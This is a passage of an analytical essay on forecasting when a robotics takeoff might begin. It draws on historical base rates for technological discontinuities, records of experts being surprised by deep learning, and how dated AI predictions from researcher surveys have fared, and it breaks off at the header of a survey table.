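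Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how progress at a constant rate could still surprise people. It imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark in the year the AI goes from 5 to 15, and the whole of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

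With a perfect base rate for discontinuities, forecasters would know how often to expect the sudden advances that might start a robotics takeoff early. They would still not have a base rate for takeoffs, because a takeoff, though self-reinforcing by definition, could start without a jump on any measure.

### The ten largest jumps

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, some of them by offering a bounty. It then looked for historical data and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities.

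| Event | Measure | Years early | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | About 8,500 | Began a century of rapid growth in pyramid height |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Telegraphs already worked on land, but ocean cables kept failing |
| SS *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One famous engineer wanted to build it |
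| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Investors returned after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Planes were already faster than ships but had lacked the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | 132 | A valuable crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
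| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | A missile had to be very fast to get across at all |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials that theory had seemed to rule out |

The published totals look inconsistent, mostly because they count different things. Grace first mentions 37 trends, but her summary and AI Impacts' main page both give 38. In total, 63 events caused 88 discontinuities, because one event can show up on several trends. The pyramid counts three times because AI Impacts tracked three measures of height. The ten events in the table account for 14 discontinuities on 12 trends. Of the other 53 events, five caused moderate robust discontinuities and 48 did not clearly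 break with an established trend.

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32%. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts also gives 0.02% for discontinuities across all years of all trends, but says this depends heavily on how many ancient years with poor data one includes.

None of these figures is a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It therefore describes its result as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. The figure could also be too low, since the researchers did not search the whole history of every trend and may have rejected real jumps because the surrounding data was poor. They also left out the moment when a measure first rises above zero. The first robot to do all of a family's laundry, for example, would be an infinite improvement simply because the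 measure had been zero before. AI Impacts argues that if such a first step mattered, it would also show up on a broader measure, such as the cost of getting laundry done by any means.

### What caused them

The two Atlantic speed records suggest how robots might improve abruptly. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes couldn't fly far enough, so they became faster for 16 years without affecting the record. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected all that progress at once. Robots could similarly become faster and more dexterous for years without replacing many workers, because their skills still don't transfer well enough to new places and objects. If transfer then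 became good enough, the earlier progress would suddenly become useful.

The discontinuities in nuclear weapons and superconductors depended on new science, and the Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Changes in demand explain other discontinuities better than technical progress does. According to Grace, it may have been feasible to fire a shell 25 miles high long before the Paris Gun, but not worth doing. Apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years, so extrapolating from that one ship would have been a mistake.

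Other jumps did mark the start of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump in robot performance would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and that faster progress would matter more for a takeoff than the jump itself.

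Discontinuities were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large discontinuity. In robotics, the winning time in Beijing's robot half-marathon measures a single feature, while the cost of a correctly packed box is much closer to what buyers want. Six trends are too few to prove much, but they suggest that discontinuities are less likely in the measures that would drive a takeoff.

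### Is the base rate 5% or 24%?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a base rate of 24%. The sample is less biased than AI Impacts', but the judgements are rougher, and he admitted that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many.

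He guessed that a third of his big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust ones. That leaves four out of 50, or roughly 10% with generous rounding. He also calculated that technologies took an average of 1,055 years to go from first mention to first big jump, a figure raised by those with ancient histories. Leaving out printing and counting from no earlier than 1750 cut the average to 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will jump at some point. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known. AI Impacts got the same figure, but this may be a coincidence, since it studied trends that people had picked because they looked jumpy.

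A member of AI Impacts replied that four out of 50 seemed reasonable but might be too high. The group had already investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere listed as big jumps, and three had passed its tests, slightly more than the one-third he had assumed. But many of his categories were broad, which suggested a substantially lower rate for individual technologies. "Robotics" contains dozens of technologies, so one of them may well have jumped even if jumps are rare. If a field has 20 parts and each has a 2% chance of jumping, the chance that at least one jumps is 33%. When Sempere compared broad and narrow categories, he found big jumps in 24% of each, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones (29% against 10%).

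The objection still matters for a takeoff, because not every jump in robotics would be enough to cause one. If transfer is the main bottleneck, a sudden improvement in batteries would make robots more convenient without making them useful in many more jobs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to become far more powerful very abruptly, while Paul Christiano expects more gradual progress. In the wider debate between them, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, began from an illustrative rate of one technology in 20, or about 5%, and saw no strong reason to treat AI differently. Sempere objected that his own rate was much higher. Shah replied that 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but that the debate was about a jump at the particular moment when AI first reaches roughly human level. He added that easy discoveries become rarer as more people work on a problem, and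 that the jump Yudkowsky expected was far larger than most of Sempere's examples.

Shah's main point is right, so 5% and 24% can both be reasonable answers to different questions. The chance that progress in robotics will jump at least once in its entire history is the wrong figure for estimating whether it will jump in the next decade.

### Why a base rate gives no date

Suppose that everyone agreed that 20% of technologies jump once in 50 years. To turn this into a forecast, one needs a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate $h$ is the same every year, then

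$$(1-h)^{50} = 0.8, \qquad h = 1 - 0.8^{1/50} \approx 0.0045$$

This is about 0.45% a year. The chance of a jump within ten years is 1 − 0.8^(1/5), or 4.4%.

The same calculation works for other base rates. In the table below, the halfway date is the time by which half of the technologies that jump within the 50 years would have done so.

| Share that jump in 50 years | Chance per year | Chance per decade | Halfway date |
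|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 25 years |
| 20% | 0.45% | 4.4% | 24 years |
| 40% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 22 years |

If a forecaster raises her 50-year base rate from 5% to 40%, a jump in the next decade becomes nearly ten times as likely, but the halfway date moves by only three years. That date falls near the middle of the period because a constant hazard means the chance of a jump is the same each year if none has happened yet. If she assumed instead that 20% of technologies jump within 100 years, the halfway date would be about 47 years away. Settling the base rate would therefore help to predict whether robots will jump, but would hardly help to predict when. With a 20% rate over 50 years, and assuming a jump comes in that time, the middle 80% of possible dates still run from about year 5 to year 45.

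The hazard may not be constant. Sempere noted that there might be a minimum wait after an invention, or different rates for different generations of inventors. Grace found no obvious increase in the frequency of jumps since 1800, and seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust discontinuities had happened by 1960.

### What would justify a higher rate for robots now

Some of the conditions behind earlier jumps may be present in robotics. Robot foundation models are a new approach, and general-purpose AI may be overtaking robot-specific training as planes overtook ships. When Larchenko and colleagues gave some difficult simulated tasks to a language model, the average score rose about five times as much as their own trained model's score had risen in a year. The comparison is rough because the two scores cover different sets of tasks, but it suggests about five years of progress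 at once, which AI Impacts would not count as even a moderate discontinuity.

How far such a sign should raise the hazard depends on how often it appears without a jump. Suppose that it is present before 80% of jumps and in 10% of ordinary years. If $h$ is the usual hazard, the hazard in a year with the sign is

$$h' = \frac{0.8h}{0.8h + 0.1(1-h)}$$

With $h$ at 0.45%, this comes to about 3.5% a year, or 30% over a decade if the sign persists and the hazard stays at that level. But if the sign is present in half of all ordinary years, the hazard is only 0.7% a year, or 7% over a decade.

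Grace's list of causes can't be used to tell which figure is closer, because she worked backwards from technologies that jumped. Working out the false alarm rate would require a list of technologies that had a surge of money or a promising new method and then improved at the usual pace. Excitement about a new technique is common, so it should probably raise the estimated chance of a jump only slightly. A measured trend that is about to cross a known threshold, as with rockets before 1957, should raise it more. For robots, the evidence would need to show how quickly their success rate in unfamiliar places is rising and what rate buyers need.

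### Which technologies are robots like?

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Robots belong to several reference classes with very different base rates. The table uses Sempere's judgements for most cases and AI Impacts' for cotton gins, chess and image recognition.

| Reference class | Cases | Big, clear jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | The history of robotics as a whole | 0 of 1 |
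| Automation machinery | Automation as a whole, cotton gins | 0 of 2 |
| AI applications | Chess, image recognition | 0 of 2 |
| General-purpose technologies | Printing, steam engine, railways, internal combustion engine, cars, aviation, transistor | 4 of 7 |

The three classes closest to robots have almost no cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It turns 0 of 2 into 25% and 0 of 1 into 33%, so most of the estimate comes from the imaginary cases. AI Impacts' data on AI trends is also old, ending in 2018 for chess and 2012 for image recognition.

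General-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, offer more cases, but the result depends on which ones a forecaster includes. Without cars and aviation, which are arguably uses of the internal combustion engine, the count falls to two of five. The class also consists of inventions that people remember because they changed the world, so a forecaster who places robots in it already assumes that they will be important, which is part of what she wants to find out.

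Individual entries can also change. Two early cotton gins appear to have been more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but AI Impacts suspects that records of earlier machines are missing. Counting the gins as discontinuities would raise the rate for automation machinery from zero to one in two. Sempere's entry for the transistor is based on a design called the MOSFET, which made integrated circuits possible. A critic answered that computing per dollar had been improving at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

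The last dispute is about what to measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight, but they may not have been cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. With robots, one forecaster might track how many household tasks they can do, another the cost of an hour of robot labour, and a third the number of robots sold. A single advance could produce a huge jump in the first measure and no visible change in the other two.

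Rob Bensinger, who took part in the debate with Shah, thinks that base rates from distant technologies are nearly worthless once you know something about the case at hand. He compares relying on them to standing in a bookshop and doubting that it has the book you want because most shops don't sell books. Shah regards the base rate as a starting point that detailed evidence can overturn. Their disagreement matters little for predicting a date, because a base rate spreads the chance of a jump almost evenly over the coming decades. Any reason to favour 2030 over 2050 has to come from evidence about robots and AI.

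## Expert surprise at deep learning as evidence

One candidate for such evidence is the record of experts whom AI has surprised. Most of the surprises came from deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The argument from these surprises to robots has four steps:

1. Deep learning repeatedly improved faster than experts expected.
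2. Robotics now depends on the same methods.
3. Robots may therefore improve faster than experts expect.
4. A takeoff could therefore begin without a warning that experts agree on.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, states that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Some advances did surprise experts, but "consistently" is too strong.

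### Image recognition and Go

In the annual ImageNet competition, researchers wrote programs to label photographs. Every team's program got at least 25% of them wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other team's program still got more than 25% wrong. According to Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*, the network "stunned the AI community". AlexNet still made about three times as many errors as the better human labeller reported in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, who got 5.1% wrong.

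It is hard to tell how wrong the experts were, because they could be stunned without having made a forecast. They also had little trend to forecast from. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three, four or six years of progress, depending on how the error rate is transformed, and all three figures rest on two years of data. All are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, but an error of three to six years would still matter when predicting the date of a takeoff.

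Go is a better test because some people had made predictions. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games and three of five informal ones. It also won 499 of 500 games against the best other Go programs, according to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, according to Science News' *Year in review* (2016).

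Rémi Coulom, who designed one of the leading earlier Go programs, had thought a computer victory over a top player was about ten years away. But Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, and he found people who had expected it sooner. A year earlier he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved a form of poker, when computers would surpass the best Go players, and Bowling said five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years. He was off by one year.

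Yamashita's success is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks. Progress slowed after 2011, so he might well have predicted a later date if he had extrapolated again in 2015. The early data were also poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes a warning that programs seldom played in human tournaments and so did not get ratings. It is also easy to pick out one good extrapolation in hindsight, just as it is easy to pick out one bad guess.

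### The MATH contest

The best-documented surprise concerns MATH, a set of competition math problems. In August 2021, when the best model solved 6.9% of them, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks over the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

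| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the four benchmarks were independent, calibrated forecasters would see two or more results fall outside their 90% ranges about 5% of the time. On adversarial images, however, the forecasters overestimated performance.

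The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, about three years later than they did. Their forecast for 2022 was 12.7%. On the day the forecasts fell due, Google published results for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, that raised the best score from 7% to 50%. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the 2022 forecast would have been too high instead of too low.

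Small prizes may be part of the reason, since the average payout was only about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. For 2026, they gave only about a one in four chance of a score above Minerva's 2022 result. Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse, though he admitted he had no recorded predictions from them.

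Forecasts for the next year were better. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated progress on MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions only that forecasters underestimated progress again, which leaves out the two best sets of forecasts, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's.

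Steinhardt also withdrew his view that experts were worse than professional forecasters. He had based it on hallway conversations, whereas the experts he now assessed had given formal probabilities and had a small financial incentive to be accurate. Some of the surprise that people remember experts expressing may have been about things the experts had never tried to forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

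In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on general questions) and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about topics from AI to nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

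| Outcome | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

This is stronger evidence than a quotation from a surprised professor, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and recorded everyone's answers. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more.

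The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may have known more about AI, or they may have been more optimistic about their own subjects.

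Across all 38 questions that had an answer by then, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### Why the experts were surprised

Experts were sometimes surprised because performance really did jump. Nobody could have predicted Minerva's result on MATH from the scores available in early 2022. Even so, one reader of Steinhardt's first report pointed out that researchers had tried few models on MATH, so forecasters should have allowed for a wider range of results. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Large early gains may be common on new benchmarks, which matters for robotics because many of its benchmarks are new too.

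In other cases, people were surprised because they had not looked at the available information. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva had already reached 50%, and Steinhardt thinks they had not taken this into account. This kind of surprise is a poor guide to how predictable robotics will be, since forecasters can avoid it by following the results.

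Spending can also rise unexpectedly. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. With only one GPU, AlphaGo would have been slightly stronger than its best-known rivals, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of one of them. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook. A forecaster who extended the trend from small teams on small computers was therefore predicting the results of much smaller projects than DeepMind's.

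The tournament's participants also underestimated spending. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The participants reasoned that training costs had stayed at about $10 million for years, technology companies were cutting budgets and text data was running short. One team wondered whether recent spending had been "just researchers showing off".

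People who forecast robotics could make the same mistake. *Predictions*, the State of AI Report's review of its own forecasts, describes one about investment in humanoid robots as its worst recent miss. It attributes the miss to underestimating how strongly a compelling story moves capital markets.

Selection accounts for some of the rest. Suppose that ten calibrated experts make independent forecasts, and that each is badly surprised 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them is badly surprised is

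$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

After almost any event, a journalist could find an expert who had thought it very unlikely. Coulom's forecast of ten years makes a better story than Bowling's forecast of five. This kind of selection can't explain the tournament's results, because they include all the participants, but it weakens the evidence from ImageNet and Go.

### Four surprises or one?

Four missed questions look damning, but how damning depends on whether they count as four surprises or one. Suppose that a forecaster gives 10% to each of four outcomes and all four happen. If the outcomes are independent, a calibrated forecaster would see this with probability

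$$0.1^4 = 0.0001$$

which is one time in 10,000. If a single cause drives all four, so that they happen together or not at all, the probability is 10%.

Most real cases lie somewhere between. Let $q$ be the chance that AI progress is generally fast, $a$ the chance of each outcome if it is, and $b$ the chance of each outcome if it isn't. If the outcomes are otherwise independent, then

$$P(\text{all four}) = q\,a^4 + (1-q)\,b^4$$

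With $q$ at 10%, $a$ at 80% and $b$ at 2.2%, each outcome still has a 10% chance overall. But the chance that all four happen is now about 4%, or one in 24, because a single fast period would bring most of them at once.

Whether the outcomes are independent makes a large difference to what you should conclude about the forecaster. Suppose you start with a 20% suspicion that she is too pessimistic about AI, and that if she is, the true chance of each outcome is 50% instead of 10%. Seeing all four should raise your suspicion to 99% if the outcomes are independent, but only to 56% if they share a single cause.

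The same calculation works for the tournament if we treat each group as one forecaster. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts. If the events were completely dependent, all four together would be as likely as the least likely one, the Olympiad result, which was one in 43 for the superforecasters and one in 12 for the experts.

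The truth is probably closer to the figures for complete dependence. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, so one better model can raise all three scores, and the Olympiad is another test of mathematics. One chance in 43 is still some reason to think that the superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI progress. One chance in 12 is weak evidence against the experts and a poor basis for conclusions about robots.

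### From language models to robots

The second step of the argument has become more convincing in recent years. Developers now build robot foundation models much as they build language models. A better language model can also help a robot directly, as it did when Larchenko and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra difficult household tasks in simulation. So an unexpected advance in language models could lead to one in robots, at least in planning and understanding instructions.

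It is less clear that the physical skills would improve at the same pace. Robots have far less data to learn from, and collecting more usually means running physical machines, which takes time. DeepMind could improve AlphaGo by having it play against itself, but a robot learning to load a dishwasher breaks dishes as it practises.

Brundage noticed a related gap in 2016. He thought AlphaGo was progress towards general methods for building narrow systems, but that systems which were themselves general had not yet had a comparable breakthrough and would need transfer, among other things. Language models have since become much more general, but Rivière and Denain still found that poor transfer was the main thing holding robots back. The missing breakthrough could come suddenly, but AlphaGo's success doesn't make it more likely to come soon.

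Reliability is another reason for caution. Minerva surprised people by getting half the problems in the MATH dataset right, and its mistakes did no harm. A robot that got only half its jobs right would be useless to most buyers, even if it looked impressive in a video. Later progress on MATH gives a rough idea of how long it might take to make such a robot reliable. By the start of 2025 the best score had reached 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The failure rate had fallen from 50% to about 5%, or nearly tenfold, in two and a half years. At that pace, a robot that failed half its jobs would take a little over four years to reach a 1% failure rate, which is a fiftyfold improvement. Robots might well improve more slowly, since every test takes time and can damage something.

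This weakens the fourth step as well. If robots suddenly started doing half of all household jobs in unfamiliar homes, experts might be astonished, but the takeoff would still be some way off. Their surprise would be a warning, and companies and governments might have several years to act on it.

Experts might not agree on what the warning meant. AlphaGo clearly beat Fan Hui, with five wins, but while others called the victory a sudden jump, Brundage argued that people should be slightly less impressed after accounting for the hardware and the size of the team. Some people would also know before others. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Employees of a robot company could similarly have a warning that outside experts lacked.

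### When experts expect too much

Geoffrey Hinton helped build AlexNet, which surprised experts in 2012. In 2016 he told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would plainly outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in 2021 and in 2025.

Hinton was partly right about the technology, since software did come to match specialists on some tests of reading scans. But radiologists also advise other doctors, examine patients and take responsibility for mistakes, and a hospital has to trust the software before it can do without radiologists. Hinton predicted fairly well when the technology would be demonstrated, but he treated that as the date when hospitals would deploy it. A robotics expert who watched a robot fold laundry and predicted the end of hotel laundry work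 would make the same error.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that deep learning's past surprises have contributed to overconfidence in the field. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they write that neural network researchers spent decades hearing what their method could not do, and then proved many of the sceptics wrong. As a result, they argue, these researchers tend to dismiss later doubts as more of the same, even when the doubts come from people who know the job in question.

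Narayanan and Kapoor add that many deep learning researchers have little experience turning a prototype into a dependable product. Deep learning had much of its early success in advertising and online recommendations, where mistakes do almost no harm. They say that in engineering generally, a product often needs five or ten years after a successful prototype to be ready for the mass market. If that holds for robots, an expert surprised by how early a prototype arrived should move up her forecast for mass use by less than the prototype was early.

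Parts of their essay are now out of date. They describe deep learning as working well "in a limited set of domains and tasks", and they mock the idea that researchers could get much further by adding hardware to existing neural networks. Language models have since spread well beyond those domains, using much more hardware. But their point about products doesn't depend on those claims, because a robot can be very capable and still fail too often to sell.

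Choosing Hinton's famous forecast as evidence has the same selection problem as choosing Coulom's. Broader evidence is also mixed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, including folding laundry.

### How far to move a forecast

The record is a reason to be less confident in a forecast, but not to move it earlier. Suppose a forecaster expects the takeoff to start in 2040, fourteen years from now, and her 80% range is from half that wait to twice that wait, or 2033 to 2054. After reading about AlexNet, Minerva and the radiologists, she keeps 2040 as her estimate but widens the range to between a third of the wait and three times the wait, or about 2031 to 2068.

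If her uncertainty follows a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time, the chance of a start within five years and the chance of a wait longer than forty years both rise from about 3% to 11%. The higher chance of an early start is a good reason to take modest precautions now, but her median is still 2040.

To move the median, she must also assume that forecasts about robots tend to be too late. If she had good evidence that experts overestimate such waits by 50%, she could divide fourteen years by 1.5 and arrive at 2035. She should then make the correction at once, because it would be incoherent to keep 2040 as her median while believing that the true date is probably earlier. Steinhardt would likewise have been foolish to keep making low forecasts for MATH after Minerva.

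Experts' surprise at language models is some of that evidence, because robots increasingly use the same models. But robots are also physical products that companies must manufacture, install and maintain. In this they resemble hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines, and the tournament's experts were far too optimistic about both. Nobody can tell from these cases alone which resemblance will matter more.

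A record of forecasts about robots would help more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate scores for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If organisers included robot milestones such as prices, repeat orders and success rates in unfamiliar homes, a few rounds could indicate whether experts usually underestimate or overestimate progress. The questions would need to vary enough that one new model could not settle them all.

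## How dated predictions about AI and technology have scored

Nobody has a record of predicting robotics takeoffs, but people have predicted dates for advances in AI and other technologies for decades, and some of those dates have passed. The accuracy of those predictions is a guide to how much anyone should trust a predicted date for the takeoff.

### What a fair score needs

A forecast needs wording that two graders would apply in the same way. In its surveys of AI researchers, AI Impacts asks when tasks will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do them in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't check whether a lab could do this. Patrick Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities who graded the 2016 survey, counted only milestones that someone had publicly reached, so he thinks his count is probably too low.

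A score also needs a comparison, because anyone can do well on easy questions. If $B$ is a forecaster's Brier score and $B_0$ is the score of a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", then

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_0}$$

A skill of zero means that the forecaster did no better than the rule. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament beat neither trend extrapolation nor the rule that nothing will change. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that their median forecast beat the no-change rule, though not trend extrapolation. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Similarly, someone who predicts every January that a takeoff won't start that year will be right every year until it does.

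Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for estimating probabilities, both on the AI questions and overall, but their advantage on the AI questions was only about 70% as large.

The hardest requirement to meet is time, because nobody can grade a forecast for 2040 until 2040. Anyone who already has a record of fourteen-year forecasts must have started by 2012. Checking a survey's forecasts after only a few years also makes forecasters look too cautious, because we can identify the milestones that arrived earlier than forecast but not yet those that will arrive later.

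### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from winning at poker to writing a bestseller. For each task, researchers estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore checked the answers in February 2023, six and a half years later. Because a task counted as feasible if a lab could build the system within a year, he graded the researchers' forecasts of what would be feasible within five and a half years.

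He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine would. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time and 0.33 for someone who picks probabilities at random.

Levermore also tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and his detailed results differ) if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had divided every wait by 1.5. So their 2016 forecasts had no general bias to correct.

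The score of 0.21 is less impressive against a stricter baseline. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.216. The researchers scored 0.213 to three decimal places, which is less than 2% better. Levermore rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had stated, which he considers unfair to them, but linear interpolation between the stated figures gives them 0.216, the same as the baseline.

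The researchers did know something about which tasks AI would master first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks once, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. The average over all shuffles is about 0.27, which is still clearly worse. They lost most of this advantage by being too confident about particular tasks. For instance, they gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within six years, and it did not.

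Levermore adds that his verdicts were somewhat subjective and that only eight of the forecasts had probabilities of 50% or higher. He also found that progress had been faster than expected in text and coding but slower in games and robotics. A forecast that is right about AI progress on average can therefore still be wrong about robotics.

### Dates for work already done

In 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken part in 2016. Their predictions were much worse. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. The three judges who graded the milestones agreed that this counted as playing well enough to win that tournament, but the researchers expected the milestone in 2027. Programs also learned to group unfamiliar images and to write simple Python code in 2021, but the researchers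 predicted both for 2025.

The researchers may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so read the questions as harder than they were. Alexander points out that ChatGPT offers a way to check this excuse. It came out three months after the survey and, according to the judges, met five milestones that had not yet been met when the researchers answered. They had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

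Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 median. None came later, but none could have by the time Alexander published in June 2023, because the earliest median date was 2024. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If their forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect about three of the 32 milestones to come that early. Eight is clearly more than that, though a single product caused most of the excess.

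Alexander's explanation is that many researchers choose a number of years that sounds right, such as six for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, instead of calculating a date. They then give the same number whenever someone asks. He tested this by comparing the two surveys. Every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if researchers had repeated the same number of years, and would not have moved if they had kept to their original dates. The date for the median milestone moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be a good answer in 2016 and a bad one in 2022.

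Experts who forecast progress in robotics could have the same habit. If they said "ten years" in 2016 and still say "ten years" now, their answer may express an attitude towards the problem rather than an estimate of when someone will solve it.

### The effect of wording

AI Impacts asks researchers about human-level AI in two ways. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. The researchers consistently expect full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence. It should not come later, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

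| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
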